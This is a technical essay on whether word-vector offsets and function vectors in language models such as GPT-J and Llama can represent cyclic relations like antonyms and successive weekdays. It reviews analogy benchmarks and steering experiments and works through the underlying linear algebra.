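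### Antonyms in the BATS analogy test

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which give 99,200 questions. They built word vectors by counting which words occur near each other in five billion words of English, then applied the standard offset method, with the question words excluded as answers. Their best set of these vectors gave the following scores:

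| Relation | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Superlative | strong : strongest | 57% |
| Binary antonym | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Gradable antonym | clean : dirty | 19% |
| Exact synonym | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Negation with "un-" | able : unable | 13% |
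| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Member and group | player : team | 0% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

Both kinds of antonym score far below capitals and plurals, but binary antonyms score higher than the male–female relation, which includes king–queen. The "un-" relation also links opposites, but the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it because it only runs from a word to its negative. It still scores lower than either kind of antonym, so a low score is not a sign that a relation is cyclic.

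The 33% for binary antonyms is not evidence against the proof either, because it doesn't show that one offset leads from "up" to "down" and back. Some of the correct answers may also depend little on the offset. Rogers and colleagues tested the offset method on BATS with a different set of word vectors and found that it was less accurate when the answer was further from the starting word. The two words were within ten neighbours of each other in nearly 40% of the successful questions, and more than 90 neighbours apart in over 40% of the low-accuracy questions. But they point out that, in a set of word vectors, not every word can be next to its synonym, its antonym and all its other partners at once.

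Their study also includes an example of irregular offsets for a simple relation. For each of ten verbs, they took the offset from the verb to its "re-" form and added it to "marry". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave "remarry". Of the other nine, three gave "marries", three gave "marrying", and one each gave "fiancée", "betrothed" and "eloped".

Averaging over many pairs should remove some of this noise. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) averaged the offsets of 48 pairs and tested the result on the remaining two. Accuracy on inflections such as plurals rose from 44–61% to 51–70% across three sets of word vectors. It rose only from 9–11% to 10–13% on the ten relations that BATS calls lexicographic, which include synonyms, parts of wholes and both kinds of antonym.

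Drozd and colleagues then tried a method that uses a classifier instead of offsets. The classifier is trained to recognise the kind of word that can be an answer, such as a capital city, and the method picks a likely candidate that is also close to the starting word. With one set of vectors, this raised accuracy on prefixes and suffixes from 11% to 46%, but on lexicographic relations only from 9% to 15%. The vectors therefore contained information that the offset method had missed. But the new method relies on the answers forming a different class from the starting words, and they don't in a two-way list of antonyms, where every answer is also a starting word.

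### How parallel are antonym offsets?

An analogy score depends on both the direction of the offset and the closeness of the words. Fournier and colleagues measured direction separately, using word vectors that Mikolov's group had trained on Google News. Their first measure is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation, which is 1 if all offsets are parallel and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.295 for inflections and 0.031 for lexicographic relations.

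Their second measure is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two offsets from shuffled pairs, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. Inflections scored 0.851 and lexicographic relations 0.539. Across six sets of vectors, including the input vectors of the language models BERT and GPT-2, the lexicographic score never exceeded 0.552.

These averages cover ten relations, so they don't show how parallel the antonym offsets are. Even an average cosine near zero for antonyms alone could mean either that the pairs differ in unrelated directions, or that they all differ along one line but appear in mixed order, so that positive and negative cosines cancel.

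Averaging the absolute values of the cosines would separate the two cases. The average would be 1 for pairs on a single line, whatever their order, and about 0.05 for random directions in a space of 300 dimensions.

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and tested whether the cosine between the pairs' offsets predicted the ratings. The cosine predicted ratings best for pairs such as "soldier" and "gun", where a person uses a tool. They report that it failed completely for contrasts such as "old" and "young". A measure that also used the offsets' lengths did better on contrasts, but still worse than on most other relations.

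### Similar contexts and different scales

Antonyms would be hard for word vectors even if an offset only had to lead from a word to its opposite and not back again. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors end up close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold".

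This closeness should help the offset method, given the findings of Rogers and colleagues. But synonyms also share contexts, so words such as "warm" and "boiling" can be about as close to "hot" as "cold" is. The offset has to pick out the one neighbour that differs from "hot" in the right respect.

The quality in which antonyms differ changes from pair to pair. "Hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "big" and "small" differ in size. If a model stored temperature and size along separate directions, adding the offset from "hot" to "cold" to the vector for "big" would change its temperature component and leave its size component alone. Each scale would need its own offset, which would still have to be reversed to go the other way, such as from "cold" to "hot".

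*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) describes how opposites could be regular without sharing an offset. It derives that, within a small group of related words, an antonym's vector should be a negative multiple of the word's own, once the vectors describe only differences within the group. Its example is "love" and "hate", which belong to the group of words for emotions. If a word has the vector x and its antonym has −kx, with k positive, the offset from the word to its antonym is −(1 + k)x. This offset depends on the word, and the offset from the antonym back to the word points the other way.

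### Telling antonyms from synonyms

Word vectors do hold some information about which neighbours are opposites. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, trained a small neural network, which they call a contrasting map, on 65,292 labelled pairs. The network gives each word a new, shorter vector, and training moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

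They tested it on 14,788 pairs made up of words that were not in the network's training data. A separate classifier labeled each pair as synonyms or antonyms. It was right 65–73% of the time with the original vectors and 75–88% with the new ones, depending on the set of vectors. The mistakes included "ceiling" and "floor", which the map placed close together. Other mistakes reflect doubtful labels, since the test data listed "mother" and "father" as synonyms.

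Samenko and colleagues don't compare the non-linear map with a linear one, so the gain may come partly from the training examples rather than from the non-linearity. The map is also used for an easier task than completing an analogy. It helps to recognise "hot" and "cold" as opposites when given both words, but it has no operation that produces "cold" from "hot" alone.

Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, computed offsets for antonym and synonym pairs by subtracting one word's vector from the other's, and did the same for control pairs made by shuffling the words. He used five sets of vectors, including the older word2vec and GloVe and two recent sets from OpenAI. He then plotted the offsets in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep points close together if they were neighbours in the original space. The offsets formed a swirl in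 which antonyms, synonyms and the two kinds of shuffled pair mostly occupied different parts.

The swirl still appeared when several of UMAP's settings were changed, but it depended on other parts of the method. It disappeared when UMAP compared the differences by angle instead of distance, which suggests that their lengths matter. It also didn't appear in plots made with PCA or t-SNE, though the larger OpenAI model's plots showed other distinct shapes. Without the shuffled pairs, the pattern became blurred for most of the models. Luisto offers no explanation for the swirl.

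A UMAP plot like this can suggest that antonym differences have different neighbours from synonym differences, which one can then check by other methods. It can't establish that antonym differences share a direction, because UMAP distorts the space to fit it into two dimensions, and neither the axes nor the long distances have a fixed meaning. A loop in the plot is also unrelated to returning to the first word, because each point represents a pair of words and moving along the loop leads from one pair to another.

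Luisto's classification results are more informative. Logistic regression, which can only separate two groups with a flat boundary, distinguished antonyms from synonyms no better than chance (47–52%) on the original differences. A small neural network reached 64–85% on words that were not in its training data. After the UMAP step, even logistic regression reached 72–91%, although UMAP had processed the test pairs, without their labels, when making the drawing.

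The order of the words in each pair could produce the chance-level result even if every antonym pair differed along the same axis. Swapping the two words reverses the difference vector but leaves the label unchanged. If the data contained each pair in both orders, weights w and −w would fit equally well. Because the error that logistic regression minimises is convex, weights of zero, halfway between the two, would fit at least as well as either, so the best classifier would ignore the vectors.

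### Additive updates inside language models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that language models sometimes add an offset-like vector themselves, whereas with static word vectors a researcher does the addition. They gave examples of a task to models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and converted the activation after each layer into a next-token prediction, the same way the model converts the activation after its last layer.

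When GPT-2 Medium was asked for the capital of Poland, the vector that layer 19's MLP added to the residual stream changed the model's leading prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw". If this vector represents "capital of" and not just "Warsaw", adding it when the model is asked about other countries should produce their capitals.

To test this, Merullo and colleagues wrote nonsense prompts that repeat a few random words and a country, so that the model would predict "China" in a context unrelated to capitals. When they replaced the output of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish example, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place on average, and ranked first in 21.3% of cases.

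They did the same for two other tasks. A vector for writing a word with a capital letter put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and a vector for the past tense did so in 7.8%. With GPT-J, the effect was strong for capital letters but smaller for the other two tasks. The most common failure was that the vector made no real difference, which happened for about 37% of the countries.

For a single vector from a single prompt, I think this is good evidence that part of the computation is additive. It is also closer to a true offset than the antonym function vector, because the replacement extends through the model's last MLP, so no later MLP can transform the sum.

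But all three tasks go in only one direction. In the second, for instance, a word that already begins with a capital letter needs no further change. A cyclic version would be "switch the case", where the same vector would have to turn "peach" into "Peach" and "Peach" into "peach".

Merullo and colleagues report that the mechanism appeared only in one-to-one relations, where each word has a single partner. A cyclic relation can meet that condition, as "the day after" does. A natural extension of their experiment would be to capture a next-day vector from one prompt and insert it for all seven days.

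### Analogies in Llama-2-7b

Activations also contain a lot of information unrelated to a word's meaning, such as its spelling, which can hide an offset. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to filter out this information in Llama-2-7b. They used attention heads that copy either the meaning of earlier words in a text (concept induction heads) or their exact form (token induction heads).

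Each attention head multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Feucht, Wallace and Bau summed the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads and applied the sum to every word's activation. They then did the usual arithmetic, such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", and looked for the word in the task nearest to the result. This gave the right answer 47% of the time with the original activations and 80% of the time with the transformed ones. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself with five examples in its prompt.

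The token heads worked better for changes of word form, such as "code" to "coding". In both cases, reducing the matrix to its 256 strongest directions, out of 4,096, did not worsen the results.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau include the "opposite" category from Mikolov's original test, though they write that they didn't expect it to work because the relation is cyclic. But the pairs in this category only run from a word to its negative, so cyclicity wouldn't explain a poor score. The BATS result for "un-" suggests that the relation is hard even in one direction.

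Their larger collection also has a list of antonyms and two sequence tasks, "next item" and "previous item", whose examples include months and number words. All of these test single steps. The impossibility proof also applies to the filtered vectors, so the matrix can't make a full cycle possible.

### Weekday and month offsets

The standard analogy sets, BATS and Mikolov's test, have no category for weekdays or months, and Dai treats the weekday relation only in theory.

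Studies of language models have measured properties of the days other than their offsets. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for weekday tokens with those for numbers up to 30. The match was very noisy among the input vectors, and they attribute this to the lack of an agreed numbering of the days. The comparison doesn't show how one day's offset relates to the next day's.

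Gupta and colleagues collected data that would suit a direct test. They took 49,678 web passages that end in a weekday and made seven versions of each by changing only the last word. Each passage therefore has its own offset from Monday to Tuesday, from Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. If the surrounding text shifts all seven activations by the same amount, subtracting one day's activation from another's cancels the shift. They used the data to study how the arrangement of the days changes with context, and did not test whether the same offset could be applied from day to day around the week.

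One can still calculate Fournier and colleagues' average cosine for a complete week. The seven offsets from each day to the next add up to zero. If they all have the same length, the average cosine between two different offsets must be −1/6, or about −0.17, however the days are arranged. For twelve months it is −1/11. If the days were instead evenly spaced along a line, only the step from the last day back to the first would point the other way. The average would then be +0.43, so the measure could distinguish a line from a ring.

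Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, which are consistent with days arranged in a circle. On such a circle, each next-day offset is turned by 44 to 60 degrees from the one before, so the cosine between them is between 0.5 and 0.72. Consecutive offsets are therefore more parallel than the average pair of inflection offsets in Fournier's study. But if the days are evenly spaced, the offset from Thursday to Friday is turned by 154 degrees from the offset from Monday to Tuesday, so the two point in nearly opposite directions.

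## How can adding one function vector produce antonyms and next days?

A function vector can produce antonyms because it triggers a computation rather than representing the difference between a word and its opposite. Todd and colleagues add it partway through the model, and the remaining layers compute the opposite of whatever word the prompt contains. It works like the +/− key on a calculator, which turns 5 into −5 and −5 into 5, although no single number added to both would do that.

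### Extracting a function vector

The method relies on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For antonyms, a prompt contains ten pairs, each written as "Q:" with a word and "A:" with its opposite. An eleventh word follows without an answer, and the model has to predict it at the last token, the colon after "A". Todd and colleagues turn such prompts into a vector in six steps:

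1. They run GPT-J on 100 of these prompts and record what each of its 448 attention heads outputs at the last token. The average over the prompts, written ā, keeps mainly what the prompts have in common, which is the task.
2. They make a second set of prompts with shuffled answers, so that the pairs no longer illustrate any relation. GPT-J now gives the right answer less often.
3. While GPT-J processes a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average ā from the correct prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

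   effect = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

4. They average this effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and keep the ten heads with the highest averages.
5. They add up those ten heads' average outputs for the antonym task. The sum is the antonym function vector v. Other tasks use the same ten heads, but the heads' average outputs differ.
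6. They give GPT-J a new prompt with one word and no examples, and add v to the last token's activation after layer 9, about a third of the way through the model.

The ten heads are mostly in the early and middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Using more than ten heads improves results for some tasks, but for most the gains level off at about ten.

### Antonyms in GPT-J

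With the function vector added, GPT-J gave the listed antonym for 48.2% of words. Average accuracy over six tasks, including capitals and plurals, rose from 5.5% without a vector to 57.5% with one. These figures cover only words that GPT-J gets right when given ten examples, but the results were similar without this restriction.

The 48.2% probably understates how often the model gave a reasonable opposite, because Todd and colleagues kept one answer per word and counted anything else as wrong. The test data came from a published collection that listed both "difficult" and "complex" as antonyms of "simple".

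The selection of heads also matters. An earlier trial instead added the last token's whole activation, averaged over antonym prompts. This produced antonyms too, but with only 24.3% accuracy at layer 12.

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences that look nothing like the prompts it came from. In this test, Todd and colleagues counted an answer as right if the antonym appeared within the next five tokens:

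| Beginning of the sentence | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A sentence about looking up x in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is a prompt for a synonym, but adding the vector made GPT-J complete it with "heal" when x was "injure".

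A vector is evidence about a cyclic relation only if it works in both directions. Todd and colleagues describe how they removed duplicates to get 2,398 antonym pairs, but they don't say whether the list contains both "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot". Their printed examples provide some evidence, because the vector led from "improvement" to "deterioration" and from "marriage" to "divorce", but also from "erroneous" to "correct" and from "injure" to "heal". An offset that only made words more positive would have got the first two wrong. However, none of the examples shows the same pair in both directions.

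### Next and previous items

Todd and colleagues also extracted a vector for "next item" and another for "previous item". They tested the two vectors on GPT-J and on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With ten examples in the prompt, all four models did these tasks fairly well, and "next" was usually easier than "previous". When the prompt had no examples, adding the vector in the early or middle layers made the models much more accurate than they were without it. Accuracy fell sharply when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the network or later.

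The most relevant results are individual answers from GPT-J, with the vector added at layer 9:

| Prompt | GPT-J alone | With "next item" | With "previous item" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| January | January | February | December |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

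The "next item" vector handles the wrap-around step in the first three rows. The "previous item" vector wraps around in the other direction for Monday and January. The "next item" vector makes no difference in two rows, because GPT-J already gives the next item without it.

It's unclear how reliable the wrap-around steps are, because the reported accuracies combine weekdays, months and letters with numbers and Roman numerals, which are not cyclic. Wrap-around steps are so rare in the data that a vector could fail on all of them and still score above 90%.

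Todd and colleagues also don't feed GPT-J's answers back in to go through a whole week, and their paper gives the answers for only two of the seven days.

### Why the impossibility proof doesn't apply

The proof concerns a vector v that, when added to the vector of "big", gives the vector of "small". In GPT-J, the answer instead comes from

F(x + v)

where x is the activation of the last token after layer 9 and F stands for the remaining 19 layers and the final prediction. Nothing requires x + v to equal the vector of the answer.

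The vector x belongs to the last token of the prompt, which is a colon or, in some of the sentences above, "means" or "usually". The input word comes earlier in the prompt, where its activations remain unchanged, and later attention heads can still copy information from it. So v can help turn "hot" into "cold" without being added to the vector for "hot".

A small example shows how a fixed vector can reverse two words. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The first, t, is the temperature, with "hot" at 1 and "cold" at −1. The second, s, is normally 0. The vector v adds 1 to s and leaves t alone. A later layer then computes a new temperature:

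new t = t − ReLU(t + 2s − 1) + ReLU(−t + 2s − 1)

ReLU, a common non-linear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If s is 0, both ReLU terms are 0 and the temperature stays the same. If s is 1, the formula turns a temperature of 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. The same v produces a change of −2 for "hot" and +2 for "cold" because the later layer's response to v depends on t.

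There is a loophole in the argument from cyclic relations to non-linear computation. Suppose that v only changed the model's final scores, by the same amount for every prompt. It could then still produce both antonyms of a pair if the model already slightly preferred them. Write S(cold | hot) for the unaided score of "cold" when the prompt contains "hot", and c(cold) for the fixed amount that v adds to it. For "cold" and "hot" each to beat a repetition of the word in the prompt, two conditions must hold:

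S(cold | hot) + c(cold) > S(hot | hot) + c(hot)

S(hot | cold) + c(hot) > S(cold | cold) + c(cold)

In the sum of the two conditions, the fixed amounts cancel:

S(cold | hot) + S(hot | cold) > S(hot | hot) + S(cold | cold)

So a fixed shift can work only if the model, averaged over the two prompts, already scores the antonym above the repeated word. Then v only needs to lower the scores of other answers, such as the start of a new sentence. For weekdays, the same calculation gives a condition on all seven prompts together. GPT-J repeated "Sunday" but answered "Monday" with "Tuesday", so the printed examples don't show whether it meets this condition.

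This possibility is plausible because function vectors mostly bring out what a model can already do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks on six models. The vectors worked better on tasks where the model was already more accurate without them, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.87 across models.

Todd and colleagues report evidence against a fixed shift, though they present it for a different purpose. They measured which words' log probabilities rose most when they added v. With the antonym vector and the word "static", these words included "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", which each rose by 3.7 to 4.0 (becoming about 40 to 55 times as likely, if the logarithm is natural). With the capital vector, "Damascus" rose most for "Syria", and "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose most for "South Africa". A fixed shift would raise the log probabilities of the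 same words for every prompt. Since the effect of v depends on the prompt, F can't be linear, even with a constant added.

### Adding the vector late, and rebuilding it from words

Todd and colleagues give two further reasons for thinking that v triggers a computation. The first is that adding v in the late layers has almost no effect. They argue that, if v worked linearly, the residual stream would carry it to the output equally well from any layer. They contrast v with the offsets of Merullo and colleagues, which work best in late layers. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also finds that such vectors have the strongest effect in the middle layers.

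The drop shows that later layers have to transform v, but the transformation could be linear. For example, if those layers rotate v, which is a linear operation, then a v added after them would point in the wrong direction.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B. They learned a vector by adding it to the model and adjusting it to improve the answers, rather than extracting it from attention heads. Averaged over seven tasks, including antonyms, their vectors reached 83% accuracy when added at the middle layer, compared with 37% for function vectors extracted by Todd's method. The learned vectors still had some effect when added at late layers, which is evidence against a depth beyond which a model can no longer use such a vector. The layers after the addition mainly rotated early-added vectors towards the directions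 of possible answers, and mainly rescaled late-added ones.

They then tested directly whether the effect was linear, using film reviews that the model had to label as "positive" or "negative". They fitted a matrix that uses the added vector to predict a single change in the final activations, the same for every review. A vector rebuilt from this matrix worked about as well as the original at most layers.

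A fixed change in the scores is enough to label a review, because it only has to raise "positive" and "negative" above all other words. The review's content then determines which of the two scores higher. This doesn't carry over to antonyms, which have no short list of possible answers. The words that Todd's vector raised for "static" are not the ones it would have to raise for "hot". The differences in score gains between questions are therefore strong evidence for a non-linear computation, while the late-layer drop is weak evidence.

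Todd and colleagues' other reason comes from converting v directly into word probabilities, as the model does with its last activation. The capital vector gave names of capitals, such as "Moscow" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are rarely the right answer. For "static", the gains for "lesser", "counterpart" and "destroy" were small or negative.

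They then built new vectors that gave the same word probabilities as v and used them in its place:

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The middle column shows that v doesn't produce antonyms just by making a hundred or so words more likely. In the last column, the antonym vector rebuilt from all 50,000 words keeps most of the original's accuracy. But 50,000 probabilities come close to determining a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the rebuilt vector may work only because it resembles v. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether v works through those words.

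### Testing one vector in both directions

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether task vectors can handle two-way mappings in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a question that Todd's antonym data don't settle. They combined one-way tasks with their inverses. One prompt contains both "a" to "A" and "B" to "b", so the task is to switch the case. Each combined task has order 2, meaning that applying it twice returns the original input.

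They used a related method that takes the whole activation of the last token from a prompt with ten examples and puts it into a prompt without any. The vector is called a task vector. The results for Llama-7B were:

| Task | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | Vector, both directions | Ten examples, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
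| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Antonyms of adjectives | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The function vector fails most clearly at switching letter case. With examples in the prompt, the model switches case perfectly, but with the vector it does little better than chance. It usually produces the right letter, but often in the wrong case. For English and French, the model does poorly even with examples in the prompt, so the vector is only part of the problem.

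Adding the function vector works much better for antonyms, with 73% accuracy. An offset that worked in only one direction for each pair could get at most half of the words right. If the test draws equally on both words of every pair, that accuracy means the vector works in both directions for at least 46% of the pairs.

Dong and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of a transformer. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, formed by blending the examples in the original prompt. In their model, a single example yields a prediction y = Wx, where W has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of one fixed vector a.

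If W turns x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of a. W multiplies vectors along that line by some number λ, so y = λx and x = λy, which gives λ² = 1. Then either y = x, which is copying, or y = −x, which they identify with antonyms. Switching letter case fits neither.

For weekdays, the same reasoning gives λ⁷ = 1. The only real solution is λ = 1, which leaves every day unchanged. If a task vector could do no more than a rank-one matrix, it would therefore fail to represent "the day after" for all seven days. Dong and colleagues didn't test weekdays, and the few correct answers from Todd's "next item" vector are not enough to refute the prediction.

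But the rank-one account can't be complete. Taken literally, it puts every output on the same line, which would also prevent one vector from producing 26 different capital letters. Yet Llama-7B turned lower-case letters into capitals with 91% accuracy. Another possible reason antonyms succeed is that people often write "the opposite of" but rarely write "switch the case". That would fit the finding that function vectors work best on tasks the model already does well.

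The operation a function vector selects is also less general than its name suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors worked well when they came from prompts in the same format as the test, but often lost their effect when they came from French or multiple-choice prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) looked for "concept vectors" that stay the same across formats and found them for "antonym" but not for "next" or "previous".

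### Why adding the vector twice isn't two steps

If adding v makes the model give the opposite of a word, adding 2v doesn't necessarily make it give the opposite of the opposite, because the model still runs only once when it computes F(x + 2v). Adding 2v would apply the relation twice if v were an offset between words.

In the temperature example, adding 2v sets s to 2. The formula still turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1, so "hot" becomes "cold", just as it did with v. Adding 7v has the same result, because raising s has no further effect once it is large enough to trigger the reversal. A real model may behave differently, and a vector that is too long may also disrupt it, but there is no reason to expect the model to reverse the word once for each copy of v.

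A longer function vector also seems to resemble stronger evidence that the task is "find the opposite", rather than a larger number of steps. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), each example in a prompt adds a small signal about the task to the vector, and the model gives more weight to examples that show the task clearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* likewise uses the multiplier of v as a measure of strength, choosing whichever value works best.

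*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, by Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), examines prompts in which every example adds the same number k. They traced Llama-3-8B's ability to infer k to three attention heads, which encode the last digit of k through sines and cosines with periods of 2, 5 and 10. With a period of 10, "add 3" corresponds to an angle of 108 degrees and "add 6" to 216 degrees. Doubling the vector for "add 3" makes it longer but doesn't change its angle, so getting "add 6" would require a rotation.

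Yang and colleagues added a function vector several times, though to compare methods rather than to produce repeated steps. When they added a copy of an extracted vector at every fourth layer of the model, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell from 37% to 6%. Accuracy stayed at 82% when they instead learned a separate vector for each of those layers.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to putting the model's answer into a new prompt and adding v again. This takes two steps, but it never adds v to the result of an earlier addition.

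### Combining different tasks

Function vectors can be combined by addition in another sense. Todd and colleagues gave models lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and extracted three vectors. One made the model copy the first item, another copy the last item, and the third give the capital of the first. They then calculated a vector for a fourth task:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

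The new vector should make the model answer "Paris". They did the same for other tasks and compared it with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task:

| Model and task | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, capital of the last item | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| GPT-J, capitalise the last item | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-J, antonym of the last item | 25% | 2% | 7% |
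| Llama 2 (70B), capitalise the last item | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Llama 2 (70B), antonym of the last item | 67% | 43% | 47% |

The sum works very well for some tasks, but in GPT-J it almost completely fails for antonyms, partly because GPT-J is bad at this task even with examples. The much larger Llama 2 model does better in all three columns.

These sums combine a choice of item with a separate choice of what to do with it. Yang and colleagues similarly added a vector for "English to French" to one for "masculine to feminine". With this sum, the model turned "actor" into "actrice" far more often than it did without the sum, or even with examples in the prompt. The model does not apply an operation to its own answer in either experiment, which taking the opposite of an opposite would require.

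Addition also ignores the order of operations, which often matters. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) includes a task that reverses a word and removes its last letter. Reversing "responsible" first gives "elbisnopse", while removing the letter first gives "lbisnopser". The sum of the two function vectors is the same either way, so it can't indicate which order is intended. Order doesn't matter when the same relation is applied twice, but that brings back the problem of adding 2v.

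Models can also have trouble combining tasks from examples in the prompt, without an added vector. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks, such as "opposition" and "swap", and of the two combined. The models typically failed to recognise the combination and attended about equally to the simple and combined examples.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closer to testing repeated steps, using a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adapted to track eight states. The states form the quaternion group, in which repeating any operation leads back to the start after at most four steps. Function vectors extracted from examples in prompts transferred poorly to this task, so the experimenters used the attention heads' outputs from the tracking sequences instead. A vector that produces one correct step after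 a question may therefore be of little use in a model that is already tracking a state.

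## Which linear maps do return to the start?

A linear map returns to the start after n steps if multiplying by its matrix M n times leaves every vector in the cycle unchanged:

Mⁿx = x

This only has to hold for the words in the cycle. A matrix that maps each of the seven weekday vectors to the next can map the vector for "banana" to anything.

The rotation of the circle of days meets the condition. Its matrix contains the cosine and sine of 360/7 degrees:

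R = [ 0.6235  −0.7818 ; 0.7818  0.6235 ]

The semicolon in R separates its two rows. Multiplying Monday, (1, 0), by R gives (0.6235, 0.7818), which is Tuesday. R² rotates the circle by 102.9 degrees and represents "two days after", while R⁶ represents "the day before". R⁷ is a full turn, so it returns each day to itself. Each of the seven relations therefore has its own matrix, which is why Dai suggests matrices as a way around his own theorem.

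The centre of the circle may be some point c instead of zero. The map then has to rotate the difference between x and c:

x → c + R(x − c) = Rx + (I − R)c

Here I is the identity matrix. This is an affine map Wx + b with W = R and b = (I − R)c, so adding a fixed vector can be part of a cyclic relation as long as a suitable matrix comes with it. After n steps, an affine map gives

Wⁿx + (Wⁿ⁻¹ + … + W + I)b

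If W is the identity, n steps give x + nb, the case that the impossibility proof rules out. If W is the rotation R, each step also turns the copies of b added earlier, and after seven steps they cancel unless b has a component in a direction that R leaves unchanged. The sum of the copies keeps growing in that direction.

### What a seven-step matrix looks like

Suppose that M multiplies a nonzero vector by a number λ. If applying M seven times returns the vector to its start, then λ⁷ = 1. Besides λ = 1, this equation has six complex solutions, which form three conjugate pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane that M rotates by 51.4, 102.9 or 154.3 degrees.

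Any matrix that brings vectors back to the start after seven applications is therefore a combination of fixed directions and planes that rotate by one of these three angles. Within a plane, the points may move around an ellipse instead of a circle. If the days form a simple circle, the matrix uses only the first angle. If they are seven vectors at right angles to one another, it needs all three angles and one fixed direction. So a matrix for "the day after" can exist even if the days don't form a single circle.

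For antonyms, λ² = 1, so λ is 1 or −1. The matrix leaves some directions alone and flips others.

### One mirror for many antonyms

Let p be the midpoint between "hot" and "cold", and d half the difference between them, so that "hot" is p + d and "cold" is p − d. A map that swaps the two words has to keep p and reverse d. Reflection in a mirror does this. If a is a vector perpendicular to the mirror and c is a point on it, the reflection is

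x → x − 2 [(x − c) · a / (a · a)] a

In a space of many dimensions, the mirror is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The reflection moves every word along the direction of a, so it can swap all pairs in a list only if the two words in each pair differ by a vector parallel to a and their midpoint lies on the mirror.

Antonym pairs for different qualities don't meet those strict conditions. Suppose "hot" is at (1, 0), "cold" at (−1, 0), "big" at (0, 1) and "small" at (0, −1). A reflection that swaps "hot" and "cold" leaves "big" and "small" where they are. Multiplying both coordinates by −1 swaps both pairs, because it flips both directions.

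A matrix M that can flip several directions exists under much weaker conditions. The only obstacle is a non-zero vector that is both a linear combination of midpoints and a linear combination of half-differences, because M would have to leave that vector unchanged and also reverse it. If M must also preserve lengths and angles, every midpoint has to be at right angles to every half-difference, which means the two words in each pair must have vectors of the same length.

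### Why finding a matrix proves little

If the vectors for the seven weekdays are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, some matrix maps each day to the next, whatever order the days are put in. A matrix for GPT-J's activations has about 16.8 million entries, and mapping each weekday to the next gives only 28,672 equations. Likewise, for up to 2,048 antonym pairs whose vectors are all linearly independent, some matrix swaps the words in every pair, and it would exist even if the pairs were as arbitrary as "hot" and "banana".

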